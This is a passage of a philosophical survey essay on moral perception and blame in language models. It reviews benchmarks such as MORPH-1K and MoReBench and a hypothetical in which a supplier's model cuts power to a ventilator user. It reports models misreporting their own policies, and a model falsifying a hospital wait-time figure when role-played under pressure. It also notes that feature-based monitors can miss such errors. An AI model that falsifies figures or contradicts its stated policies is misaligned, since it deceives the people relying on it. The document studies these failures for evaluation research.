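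They count a model as rule-adherent in these base scenarios if the median of those frequencies is below one half, and 19 of the 22 models met that standard. The standard is lenient, because a model could meet it while usually breaking the rule in almost half the scenarios. For most developers, though, the newer models tended to have medians below a quarter.

The researchers then changed the stories in one of three ways. They spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the agent, so that the hostages became "your family". Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and those that had followed it most strictly shifted about as much as the others. A survey of 132 people found shifts of similar size, though the people responded most to family ties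 and most of the models to the stated benefits.

This experiment doesn't show misapplication. Killing the gang's leader is killing, whether the hostages are strangers or relatives, and nothing suggests the models failed to recognize this. They gave the rule less weight when the reasons against it seemed stronger. Any error would be one of weighing, like the error Rosen attributes to Truman. It may not be an error, since the researchers chose dilemmas without an agreed answer and many people think family ties count. So "rule adherence" here measures how far a model will hold to a rule under pressure, not whether it can tell when a rule applies.

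### Judging correctly and acting otherwise

A model can also correctly judge that an act is wrong and still do it. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) presents each of 248 scenarios in two forms. One asks the model what a character should do, and the other puts the model in the character's place. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. A wait below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, the small open model OLMo-3 consistently answered that Dana should enter the true figure. When put in Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

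OLMo-3 took the option it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios where it sometimes gave in to the pressure, and in about one in ten of the matching scenarios with the pressure removed. Part of the gap between its judgments and its actions therefore comes from the set-up, in which it reasoned before judging but not before acting. Two of the five models tested this way showed a clear gap. One was Meta's version of Llama 3.1, but a version that another developer trained further from the same underlying model showed no detectable gap.

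Aristotle's incontinent man is a better comparison here than the supplier's model. The model that plays Dana classifies the false entry correctly when it isn't the one acting, so it can make the judgement. It could still be misapplying the principle when it acts, if it stops seeing the entry as dishonest while playing Dana. Asking it to classify the entry while it is playing Dana would help to settle that.

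In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their safety policies in 45 areas and then tested whether they followed them. The share of responses that matched the stated policy ranged from about 25% for Llama 3.3 to 80% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. Llama 3.3 claimed to refuse without exception in 36 of the 45 areas, but it refused 56% of clearly harmful requests, and 19% when the researchers rewrote the requests in other forms.

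The drop after rewriting could come from misapplying a rule. Aquinas thought that an agent can be wrong about whether a principle covers an act only when the act is described in different words from the principle, and a rewritten request describes the act in different words. But the model may never have had a rule of refusing without exception, and may have stated one only because it was asked for a rule. Mittal treats the stated policies as what a model is willing to articulate, and doesn't claim that they reveal its actual policy. Asking the model which area a rewritten request belongs to would separate the two explanations. If the model places the request correctly and then complies with it, misclassification isn't the problem.

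### What a model's assent is worth

All these experiments start from a principle that a model has affirmed. An affirmation is strong evidence that a speaker holds a principle only if someone who didn't hold it would be much less likely to affirm it. Suppose that 99% of those who hold a principle would affirm it, and so would 95% of those who don't. Then hearing it affirmed multiplies the odds that the speaker holds it by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A language model learns from text in which nearly everyone agrees that seriously harming people is wrong, and its developers then train it to give answers that people approve of or that follow written guidelines. It would probably affirm the principle whether or not the principle affected its other answers.

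Few people would deny that cruelty is wrong, so a person's saying so isn't strong evidence that she can recognise it. We trust it mainly because of what we know about people. A child learns the word "cruel" when someone stops her pulling the cat's tail, long before she can state any principle about cruelty. By the time she can state one, we can expect her to recognise ordinary cases. Medical exams rely on the same connection, because students who can describe measles can usually recognise it. A model can learn to state a principle without learning to apply it, so we have to test both. *Potemkin Understanding* does this for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, testing whether models can define a concept and then classify, produce and edit examples of it. Someone could build the same kind of test for cruelty or harm.

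A model's assent also depends heavily on the form of the question. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that models lean towards answering "no", even across two logically equivalent versions of a dilemma. OLMo-3 chose a different option in 30% of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios when the question was paraphrased. People are susceptible to such effects too, but we would doubt that someone held a principle if their view of it changed that often with the wording.

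### Better evidence that a model holds a principle

The obvious remedy is to test how the model applies the principle to cases it can't have memorised. The cases should come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as whether the parents consented, and the verdict should change only when that detail matters. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) shows how to check that a judgement doesn't depend on a remembered phrase. It tests sentences that people find absurd, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that it is". Rewording the sentences, or inserting other material in the middle, didn't make the models accept them. The study also keeps the form and changes the situation. The altered riddles did much the same, and models often failed them.

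A model's correct verdicts don't show that it holds our principles, because it may reach them on other grounds. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that models mention broken promises much less often than human annotators do, and mention harm and disrespect more. Such a model could for years condemn the same acts we do, then misjudge the first broken promise that neither harms nor disrespects anyone. That error would show that the model hadn't held our principle about promises, and so wasn't misapplying it.

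We can also check whether a model's principles have a stable order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) compares seven moral principles in all 21 pairs by asking models to choose between military targets that would cause different kinds of collateral damage. A model that puts care above loyalty and loyalty above authority should also put care above authority. If it doesn't, it may be picking whatever each question suggests. But consistent choices wouldn't show that the model understands what falls under each principle, since it could rank the words in a fixed order and still misjudge every new case. A further test is to ask models to find the relevant features in stories that don't point them out.

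The remaining source of evidence is the model's internal activity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found directions in the internal activity of 14 models that correspond to concerns such as care and fairness. Strengthening or weakening activity along one of these directions changed the models' moral answers in predictable ways. This is better evidence than assent because it identifies something that influences the answers. But that activity might respond to moral words rather than moral content. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tries to separate the two by showing models pairs such as comforting and mocking a crying child, sometimes followed by "is morally" and sometimes only by "is".

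A reliable internal measure of this kind could help with version C of the ventilator case, where the model writes that the customer will probably die but doesn't count this as harming her. If the model's representation of harm is active whenever it handles customers on dialysis but inactive when it writes about this customer, that would suggest that the model holds the principle but fails to see that it applies here. If the representation is active here too and the model still disconnects her, something other than misclassification explains the decision, even if the log records it as only ending a service.

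## Language models looking for what matters in a cluttered story

A model can misjudge a case because it overlooks the fact that ought to decide it. In people, Blum and others call this a failure of moral perception. Researchers who study language models call the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation moral sensitivity, and until recently they seldom tested it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the vast majority used scenarios that highlight the relevant features. Tests like that can't detect the error in version D of the ventilator case. A test scenario would mention the ventilator, the debt and little else, whereas the supplier's model had to find the ventilator in a customer's file.

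### Familiar stories and new ones

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (*Discerning What Matters*, 2026) compared six language models with lay people in two experiments to find out how models perform without this help. A first version of the paper appeared in June 2025, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

For the first experiment, the researchers took twelve short moral stories, almost unchanged, from published collections. Each model answered all twelve, and 22 lay people answered three each. For every story, they had to list the morally relevant features, weight each feature, explain why it mattered, reach an overall judgement, and name any further information they would want. A separate group of 590 assessors then read pairs of answers to the same story and chose the better answer on each of the five tasks.

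The researchers used these choices to give each model a score, β, on each task, with the lay answers fixed at zero. A model's β is the natural logarithm of the odds that an assessor prefers its answer to the lay one, so zero means even odds. At 0.4, assessors would choose the model's answer about 60 times in 100, and at −0.4, about 40 times in 100.

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

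The second experiment used twelve vignettes that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant details and could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers chose 30 narratives from a pool of 351 unpublished ones and had GPT-4o rewrite them without morally loaded words. An independent expert in moral philosophy then picked the best twelve. Lay people, professional philosophers and models answered the questions, and 586 new assessors compared the answers.

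The table shows β for the first task, finding the relevant features. The figures in brackets show how often assessors would choose the model's answer over the lay one.

| Model | Published vignettes | New, cluttered vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58 in 100) | No significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56 in 100) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54 in 100) | −0.14 (47 in 100) |
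| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53 in 100) | −0.35 (41 in 100) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45 in 100) |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than lay people at weighting the features they had found. No model differed significantly from lay people in explaining why the features mattered or in drawing a conclusion from them. Philosophers did no better than lay people on any task.

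We would expect this pattern if some models, like Blum's Theresa, had trouble noticing what matters but reasoned normally about whatever they noticed.

However, the second experiment used new stories rather than cluttered copies of the first twelve. The new stories were unfamiliar, lacked loaded words and contained irrelevant detail, and the assessors were mostly British instead of mostly North American. Claude's fall from 0.14 to −0.35 could therefore be due to the irrelevant detail, the missing loaded words, or the absence of the new stories from its training data. Kilov and colleagues suggest that memorisation may have helped the models in the first experiment. GPT-4o had also rewritten the new stories before answering questions about them, which may have given it an advantage.

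The lay answers weren't typical either. For each vignette, the researchers kept only the best of several answers, looking for ones that named substantive moral features. A β of zero therefore represents a fairly attentive person. This makes the models' success with the published stories more impressive and their failure with the new ones less serious.

The differences are also modest. Even Claude's answers would win about four comparisons in ten. The assessors often disagreed, and on average about 73% of them sided with the majority. Ten people choosing at random between two answers would average about 62%, so the assessors agreed more than chance would predict, but not by much. The researchers acknowledge that the assessors may also have responded to style, since models and people write differently.

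The finding that the models reasoned as well as people is less well supported than the finding that some of them noticed less. The researchers planned the experiment to detect a difference of about β = 0.4 between the best and worst systems, and could easily have missed a smaller one. The tasks also built on each other, so anyone who had listed poor features then had to give reasons for them. All twelve stories concern dealings between individuals, so the results may not apply to institutional decisions.

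An answer can also lose on the first task either by leaving out the fact that matters or by surrounding it with trivial ones. Only the omission resembles version D, and it doesn't show why the model left the fact out. Nobody asked the models about the facts they had omitted. If Claude had agreed at once that a missing fact mattered, it would have passed the prompting test, and its problem would have been a failure to notice the fact. If it had replied that the fact was unimportant, it would have been more like the model in version C.

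### Adding noise to a thousand stories

Much the same team reached a more hopeful conclusion with newer models. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, wanted a test that would need neither human assessors nor a model as judge. A model that judged moral sensitivity would need the very ability that the test is supposed to measure. Human assessors are expensive, and people on survey sites increasingly submit answers that an AI has written. (The 2025 experiments recruited through one of those sites, so this worry applies to their lay answers too.)

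Irrelevant additions to a story shouldn't change what matters in it. The researchers therefore asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a story, then added irrelevant details and asked again. They could compare the two lists without deciding whether either was right.

Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 stories of about a hundred words each, written by GPT-5.4. The stories cover the five kinds of concern in Moral Foundations Theory, alone and in pairs, and four social settings that range from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. The researchers added noise by starting the prompt with an unrelated anecdote that was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, by adding irrelevant details to the story, or by placing an unrelated chat history before it. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced three lists for every version at high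 reasoning effort.

To compare two lists, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a row of 4,096 numbers that can be treated as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The researchers measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each feature in one list, they found the closest match in the other, then averaged the similarity scores of these matches.

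Even lists about unrelated stories are somewhat similar, because both describe moral considerations. The researchers therefore measured the similarity of lists from 500 pairs of unrelated stories for each model and used the average as a baseline. These baselines ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. The average similarity between lists for clean stories and lists for their noisy versions ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, and every model scored at least about 0.16 above its own baseline. The researchers also tested a very small older model, and several of its scores were at or below the baseline, so the measure can detect a model whose lists change with the noise.

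A model can score high and still fail in several ways. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could give the same generic list for every story and score as perfectly stable. The floor helps rule this out, because such a model would also score very high on unrelated stories, and these models didn't. But the floor can't detect a model that misses the same important fact in both the clean story and the noisy one.

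Averaging can also hide an omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean story. In its list for the noisy story, nine of them have matches that score 0.86, but the tenth is missing, and its nearest match scores only 0.61. The average is 0.835, well within the range the researchers report. If the tenth feature was the customer's ventilator, the model has made the mistake in version D with little effect on the score.

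The noise significantly changed the number of features in the lists for 34 of the 40 combinations of model and type of noise. The researchers think the models mostly split or merged the same points, but accept that some of the changes may reflect moral shifts that their measure is too coarse to detect.

The most important limit of MORPH-1K is that its stories tend to contain moral words. The researchers wanted clear examples, so they favoured stories whose words scored highest in a dictionary of moral vocabulary, and they instructed GPT-5.4 to leave the existing wording alone when it added irrelevant details. The 2025 experiment had removed such moral words. MORPH-1K therefore shows that newer models can ignore clutter when the important facts are described in moral terms. It doesn't test whether a model would pick out a line in a customer's file such as "home ventilator, battery six hours",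 which has no moral words in it.

### Philosophers' checklists

Other researchers have compared what models mention with what experts think they should mention. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with a checklist. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the checklists, which have 23,018 criteria in total. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. In others the model has to act, for instance as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Nearly two-fifths of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations. Another language model decides which criteria a response meets.

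The reasoning models of 2025 met, in their reasoning, between 32% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 69% (a Qwen3 model) of the criteria for identifying considerations. Some developers release only a summary of a model's reasoning, so these figures may understate what the models considered. Even so, it is striking that Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients when it reasoned about using AI for mental health assistance.

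Another mistake shows how a low mark can mislead. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not infer that players who rely on the tutor too much may think less independently and then do worse in a coming tournament. Like the model in version B, it missed an ordinary inference, one that a coach with no moral opinions could have made.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the benchmark underrates models because it compares checklists written by philosophers with open-ended analyses written by models. A good analysis leaves out minor points that a checklist would include. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' content these contained. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89.0%, GPT-5.4 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6%. The same models' open-ended analyses had scored between 68.2%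 and 71.9%.

They also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too demanding. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, not one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the criteria as breaking this rule and proposed more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The benchmark's own data give this argument some support. Experts wrote essays for 30 of the dilemmas, and those meant to be of high quality averaged only 0.53 out of 1.

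But more general criteria are easier to meet, so scores were certain to rise somewhat whichever model wrote the answers. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 under the new criteria, almost as much as GPT-5.4. Four other small models, with three to eight billion parameters, captured 81.2% to 86.2% of the philosophers' content when they wrote checklists, but their open answers scored only 53.5% to 58.4%. Perhaps any modern model can easily identify what can matter in a dilemma. The test may also fail to distinguish perceptive answers from thorough ones.

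A checklist rewards naming many considerations, so someone who lists forty will probably cover most of the twenty-three that a philosopher chose, even if they have no idea which should decide the case. McDowell's loyal friend and the person who goes to the party instead could write the same list, since they differ only in which fact stands out to them. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Position*, that the original benchmark may reward a model for mentioning considerations it never uses in its decision.

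Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared only in the models' checklists or only in the philosophers', and the models had 2.26 times as many. But most of their surplus was advice on how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions or linking the reasons to the conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits the two sides were about even, with 878 points unique to the models and 917 unique to the philosophers. The philosophers more often added particular effects, such as those on someone's career or reputation, or on an institution. Separating facts from assumptions is good advice in almost any case, whereas a model can mention that this customer's battery lasts six hours only if it picks that detail out of her file.

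Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas and explicit analysis. They accept that a model could write an excellent checklist and still fail in a messier setting, where it must work out for itself what matters.

### An unpleasant anecdote before the choice

Experiments on people have found that the smell of cinnamon rolls makes them more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower less so. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant details affect models in a similar way. They placed a short anecdote or a picture before each moral question, drawing on 30 of each. Some were pleasant, such as a picnic, some were neutral, and some were unpleasant, such as a foul smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty.

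When a question had a clearly better answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant anecdotes reduced the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the better action by more than 30% on average. The effect on the other models was smaller. Unpleasant anecdotes also generally made the models judge other people's conduct more harshly, but GPT-4.1, the largest model in the study, showed no significant change. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and in two cases it made things worse. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

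Llama 3.2 3B is an odd case because pleasant and neutral anecdotes also lowered its scores. Any extra text seems to have disrupted it. One of Zhu and Lazar's checklists, from a model of the same name and size, captured 81.2% of the philosophers' content. The model can therefore list most of what matters in a dilemma, yet an anecdote about a smell can disrupt its choice in an easy case.

This doesn't show that the anecdote hid the relevant facts from the model. A reasoning trace from a small Qwen model suggests another explanation. After an anecdote about a roommate who doesn't care about cleanliness, the model speculated that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and considered what such a person would probably do. It had replaced the question of what to do with a prediction of what someone in a bad mood would do. A person who did that might see the hit-and-run victim clearly and still predict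 that an irritable driver would go home.

MORPH-1K took its anecdotes from the same collection of 30, but its models' lists of what matters stayed stable. The two results are compatible, because its models were newer and mostly much larger, and because listing what matters is a different task from choosing what to do. Finding out which difference was responsible would require giving the newer models the choosing task or the older models the listing task.

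### What an answer depends on

The difference between listing and choosing matters to Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), who argue in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, that right answers alone don't prove competence. They distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing such outputs "based on morally relevant considerations". Suppose two suppliers' models both keep a customer's ventilator running, one because the customer would die without it and the other because it never disconnects anybody on a Friday. Their records may look equally good if every such case has fallen on a Friday, but the second model could disconnect a customer with a ventilator on a Thursday.

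Haas and colleagues think competence matters because it helps predict what a model will do in untested cases. UAB, a co-author's university, gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organs for transplant. Haas and colleagues recommend tests that try to break a model's good behaviour as well as tests that try to confirm it. The altered dilemmas show why both are needed, since a model can answer the original correctly from memory.

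MORPH-1K is one of the tests that try to break good behaviour, but it doesn't do everything Haas and colleagues want. Kilov and colleagues define moral sensitivity as identifying the relevant features and using them "as the basis for action", but their benchmark measures only whether a model identifies them. A model could list a ventilator as relevant and then base its decision on something else. To test whether the model uses the ventilator in its decision, we would need to add or remove it and see whether the decision changes.

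We could also look inside the model for whatever produces its moral verdicts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, from November 2026, describes an attempt at this in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers began with components that look moral because they change a model's answer to a moral question. They then checked whether these components respond to moral content, to judgements of any kind, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt.

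The researchers used 227 pairs of short phrases, which five people had rated without knowing the purpose of the study. Some pairs differed morally, such as the one about the crying child. Others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the use of evidence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a first camping trip. In each model they examined ten attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. These heads contributed about as much to the non-moral verdicts as to the moral ones. The ratio between their shares in the two kinds of verdict was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. Removing the heads weakened the model's preference for the better phrase by roughly a fifth to a quarter, for moral and non-moral pairs alike.

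The researchers also examined features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that a separate program learns to pick out. The features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". They responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" almost as strongly as to a moral phrase. Without "morally" in the prompt, their response to moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its former level.

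A monitor that used features of this kind to catch the error in version D would probably stay inactive while the model read "home ventilator, battery six hours", whether or not the model understood the line. It might activate later, when someone asked whether the disconnection was morally acceptable, but then the question itself would have activated it.

The models carry information about moral content, but elsewhere in their activity. The researchers gave them phrases followed by "is a matter of", and in 81% to 92% of cases the models gave the highest probability to the standard that human raters had chosen out of five. A harder test used pairs of phrases, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. These two phrases have the same verb and describe the same danger, and neither contains a moral word. A classifier trained on the models'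 internal activity for other phrases identified the moral phrase in 90% of 23 such pairs.

The models' verdicts reflected this information less consistently. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the model judged harm to someone else more severely than the same harm to oneself. The other 17 showed no clear difference. The study had only 23 pairs, so it could have missed small differences, and a person might also think both drivers are equally foolish. But some of the models might register that the child's seatbelt is a moral matter without giving this any weight in their judgement.

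If larger models work in the same way, they have no separate moral faculty that could fail. Their moral verdicts come from the same machinery as their verdicts about tents and manners, much as Väyrynen suggests that people need no special sense to recognise cruelty. A model that overlooks a ventilator would then have failed to apply its general capacity for evaluation to a relevant fact. The study used small models and short phrases in which the decisive word is easy to see, so it doesn't show what happens when that word appears in one line of a long file.

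### From the models of 2024 to those of 2026

The case for a separate failure of moral perception is strongest for the models of 2024 and early 2025. Three of the six tested did worse than people at finding what mattered in unfamiliar, cluttered stories, although they reasoned about as well as people afterwards. The other three, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3, showed no significant deficit with the same stories.

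For the models of mid-2025, the best evidence comes from comparing open answers with checklists. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out more than a quarter of what the philosophers wanted when it wrote an open answer, but named most of it when asked for a checklist. Asking for a checklist is a mild form of the prompting test, since it adds no facts or arguments. The result suggests that the model knew the missing points could matter but hadn't brought them up, which makes it look more like version D than version C. But it may have judged some of them too minor to mention, as a human essayist would.

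Clutter alone no longer seems to be a problem for the models of early 2026, at least when a model reasons at length and is asked what matters. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar goes further. He thinks current systems probably reason about morality better than the median human and appear to have the perceptual abilities that earlier systems lacked. He distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is being disposed to act on them, and says his group has mostly studied the first. Lazar co-authored the 2025 experiments, MORPH-1K and the work on checklists. The change of view is more credible because the same people reported the earlier failures, but researchers outside the group have yet to confirm it.

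We could test for version D directly by giving a current model two hundred customers' files and the authority to disconnect people who don't pay. A few files would include a plain line about a ventilator, with no moral words and no hint that the task involves ethics. Each of these would have a twin that is identical except for that line. A model that has noticed the line should treat the twins differently. If it disconnects a customer with a ventilator, we would first ask it what equipment she has at home, and then whether that equipment matters to the decision. If it answers both questions correctly and immediately restores the supply, it had the fact and the moral belief but used neither when it disconnected her.

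## Whether the error excuses a language model

Suppose nobody restores the customer's supply in time and she dies. In versions B, C and D of the ventilator case, the supplier's model had the decisive facts and accepted that seriously harming people is wrong. Someone might excuse it by saying that it didn't realise it was harming her.

That plea is an excuse, a consideration that removes or reduces blame for a wrong act. An excuse makes sense only for an agent that people can, in general, fairly blame. A toddler is exempt, meaning that she isn't a fit target of blame at all. When she pulls out her grandfather's drip, nobody asks whether she was careless in forming her beliefs about drips. If language models are exempt too, the model needs no excuse in any version of the case, whether its error was moral or factual.

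### Whether anyone can fairly blame a model

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a disagreement between writers who think a sufficiently complex AI system could have the capacities that moral agency requires and sceptics who think current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) make their case in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* by comparing two taxi drivers. Travis cares only about profit. Driving down a long, narrow lane at night, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive round him, and stopping or turning back would cost time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal. It detects the same circumstances, calculates that running the man over is the most efficient option, and does it. Most people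 would call Travis ruthless. The question is whether Tesber lacks something an agent must have to be ruthless.

Altehenger and colleagues think the error doesn't excuse a language model. They use Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's account of blame, on which an agent is to blame for an act if it acted that way because it doesn't want something right or good, such as not killing people, for its own sake. So they have to show that Tesber can want things and that it killed because it lacked such a desire.

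They argue that Tesber can want things on most theories of desire, and consider the question open only on the theory that desires consist in dispositions to have feelings. If a desire is a disposition to do whatever one represents as a means to some end, Tesber wants profit. It also wants profit if a desire is a state whose function is to produce such behaviour, since design or learning can give a state that function. On Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory, to want something is to have a learning system that treats signs of it as a reward, and reinforcement learning works in this way.

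A missing desire explains an act only if the agent could easily have had that desire. For example, crops fail because the rains didn't come, not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, though either event would have saved them. On this view, the absence of a desire not to kill people helps explain what Tesber did, since its designers could easily have given it one. A toddler probably couldn't easily have had so sophisticated a desire, so the argument doesn't make toddlers blameworthy.

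Tesber is indifferent to human life, so it most resembles the model in version E. In versions C and D, the model would have left the supply on if it had judged that it was seriously harming the customer, so it isn't obvious that it lacks a desire it ought to have. The reward theory is also hard to apply to some language models. Developers train them with rewards, but a finished model may work for months without further learning, and it is unclear whether a learning system that no longer runs still gives it desires.

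Altehenger and colleagues have a thin kind of blame in mind. To blame an agent in this sense is to judge it ruthless, for example, and to disapprove of what it did. This doesn't justify punishment or resentment. The distinction helps them answer the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who hold that robots can't be responsible because engineers gave them their goals, as a manipulator might give goals to a person. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a man made ruthless by evil neuroscientists is still ruthless, even if it would be unfair to punish him.

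Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models are not the kind of agent that can be responsible, because responsibility requires making commitments and treating one's acts as one's own. Keshet also argues that a language model only maps an input to probabilities for its output, and that picking at random from those probabilities isn't choosing. This argument about mechanism is weak by itself, since a complete account of a brain might also mention only causes and probabilities. The argument about commitment is harder to answer. When a person says that harming people is wrong, others can hold her to it. OLMo-3 often changes its choice when someone merely paraphrases the question, and it is hard to say what a model like that is committed to.

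If blame requires commitment, the version of the model with the best intentions is the most open to blame. *Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* counts an agent as prima facie blameworthy when it violates a norm it is committed to. That could describe the model in version C, if its affirmation is sincere, but not the model in version E, which has no commitment against this sort of harm. *Indifference as excuse* (2023) similarly argues that the more a person does wrong out of indifference, the less blameworthy she is in a properly interpersonal way. Altehenger and colleagues would say the opposite about Travis. The two claims may be compatible, because we can call someone ruthless even when there is nothing in him that a reproach could appeal to.

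Others set a lower bar for responsibility. Porter (2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, on which free will depends on responding to reasons and having the right values, not on being free of causes. According to Hudson's press release for Aalto University, Frank Martela argues that agents built on language models have free will in a functional sense. But good results on moral tests wouldn't settle whether a model is responsible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates moral competence from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. A model could list everything that matters in a customer's file and still not be blameworthy.

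Blaming a model might still be useful. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) doubt that blame could serve as retribution against a system that plausibly feels no pain. But they think it has other valuable functions, such as protesting what happened and affirming the norm the system broke. If usefulness were the only reason to blame, however, excuses would no longer matter, because a protest can be just as useful when its target couldn't have known better.

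Thin disapproval may therefore be appropriate for some models, but there is only weak evidence that current models have commitments stable enough to warrant resentment or a demand for apology. If some blame does apply, the next question is whether ignorance removes it.

### Harman's case, and the replies of Wieland and Sliwa

Harman begins with an attractive argument for excusing moral ignorance:

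1. Someone who acts wrongly on a false moral view is to blame for the act only because she is to blame for the view.
2. She is to blame for the view only if she managed her beliefs badly, for instance by ignoring an objection.

Anyone who thought carefully and still got it wrong would then have an excuse. Harman rejects both steps. An act is blameworthy when it comes from caring too little about what matters morally, and a belief can be blameworthy for a similar reason, so blame for one need not derive from blame for the other. A Mafia man who thinks it right to kill a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money shows too little care for the shopkeeper's life both in believing this and in killing him. His attitude is no better if he reached the belief through careful reflection.

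Harman accepts that the Mafia man was unlucky in his upbringing but denies that this excuses him. A drunk driver who kills a child is more to blame than an equally drunk driver who happens not to meet one, and someone can likewise be unlucky in becoming a bad person and still be to blame. By this reasoning, a language model's training wouldn't excuse it.

Harman argues that someone who does wrong because of a false moral belief can be more to blame than someone who does wrong knowingly. She compares two campaigners against same-sex marriage. Kurt sincerely believes homosexuality is wrong, though he has no false non-moral beliefs about it. Louis thinks same-sex couples should be able to marry but works for whoever pays him most. Mark, who can't marry his partner as a result, can resent both men for working against his rights, but he can also resent Kurt for thinking his relationship worth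 less than other people's. Harman concludes that Kurt is more to blame than Louis.

Wieland separates two ideas in Harman's position, that moral ignorance always shows a lack of good will and that the moral truth is always accessible, and challenges both. The ideas support each other. If anyone who cared enough would have found the truth, missing it shows too little care. But missing a truth beyond a conscientious person's reach needn't show anything about how much she cared. *Borderline personality disorder and moral responsibility* raises a similar worry about people who weigh the evidence carefully and take others' testimony seriously, but favors Arpaly's version of the quality-of-will view, on which a bad will involves ignoring evidence.

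Sliwa rejects an assumption that Harman and Rosen share, that an excuse either removes blame completely or is no excuse at all. Some excuses are better than others. A debilitating migraine, for example, is a better excuse for missing a friend's birthday party than a slight headache. Wrongdoing leaves what Sliwa calls a "normative footprint", a set of changes in what people owe each other, what they may feel and how they may treat each other. If you betray a friend's secret, you owe her an apology, and she is entitled to be angry and to stop confiding in you. An excuse makes this footprint smaller but need not erase it.

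Sliwa tests whether moral ignorance excuses with the case of Anna, a journalist who is about to travel to a dangerous region and doesn't know whether evading her family's questions would be lying to them. A friend whose judgement she trusts tells her, wrongly, that it is permissible, and she does it. If the friend had advised her correctly and she had deceived her family anyway, they might feel more betrayed and she would owe them a more serious apology, so moral ignorance does reduce blame. But it doesn't remove blame altogether. If Anna had deceived them in a psychotic episode after someone slipped her a drug, it would be inappropriate for them to insist on an apology once they understood what had happened, though they could reasonably expect one from the misadvised Anna.

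Sliwa deliberately avoids examples of slaveholders and gangsters, because people find it hard to set aside what they know and may doubt that anyone sincerely thinks slavery permissible. But a result about close calls may not extend to gross errors, and Sliwa allows that moral ignorance sometimes makes no difference. A false moral belief seems to lessen blame in cases like Anna's, where she misjudges a hard question and insults nobody, but it can add to blame in cases like Kurt's, where the mistake consists in thinking less of Mark. The model in version C is more like Kurt, since it isn't a close call whether a supplier may let a customer die over an unpaid bill.

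### The five versions under four views

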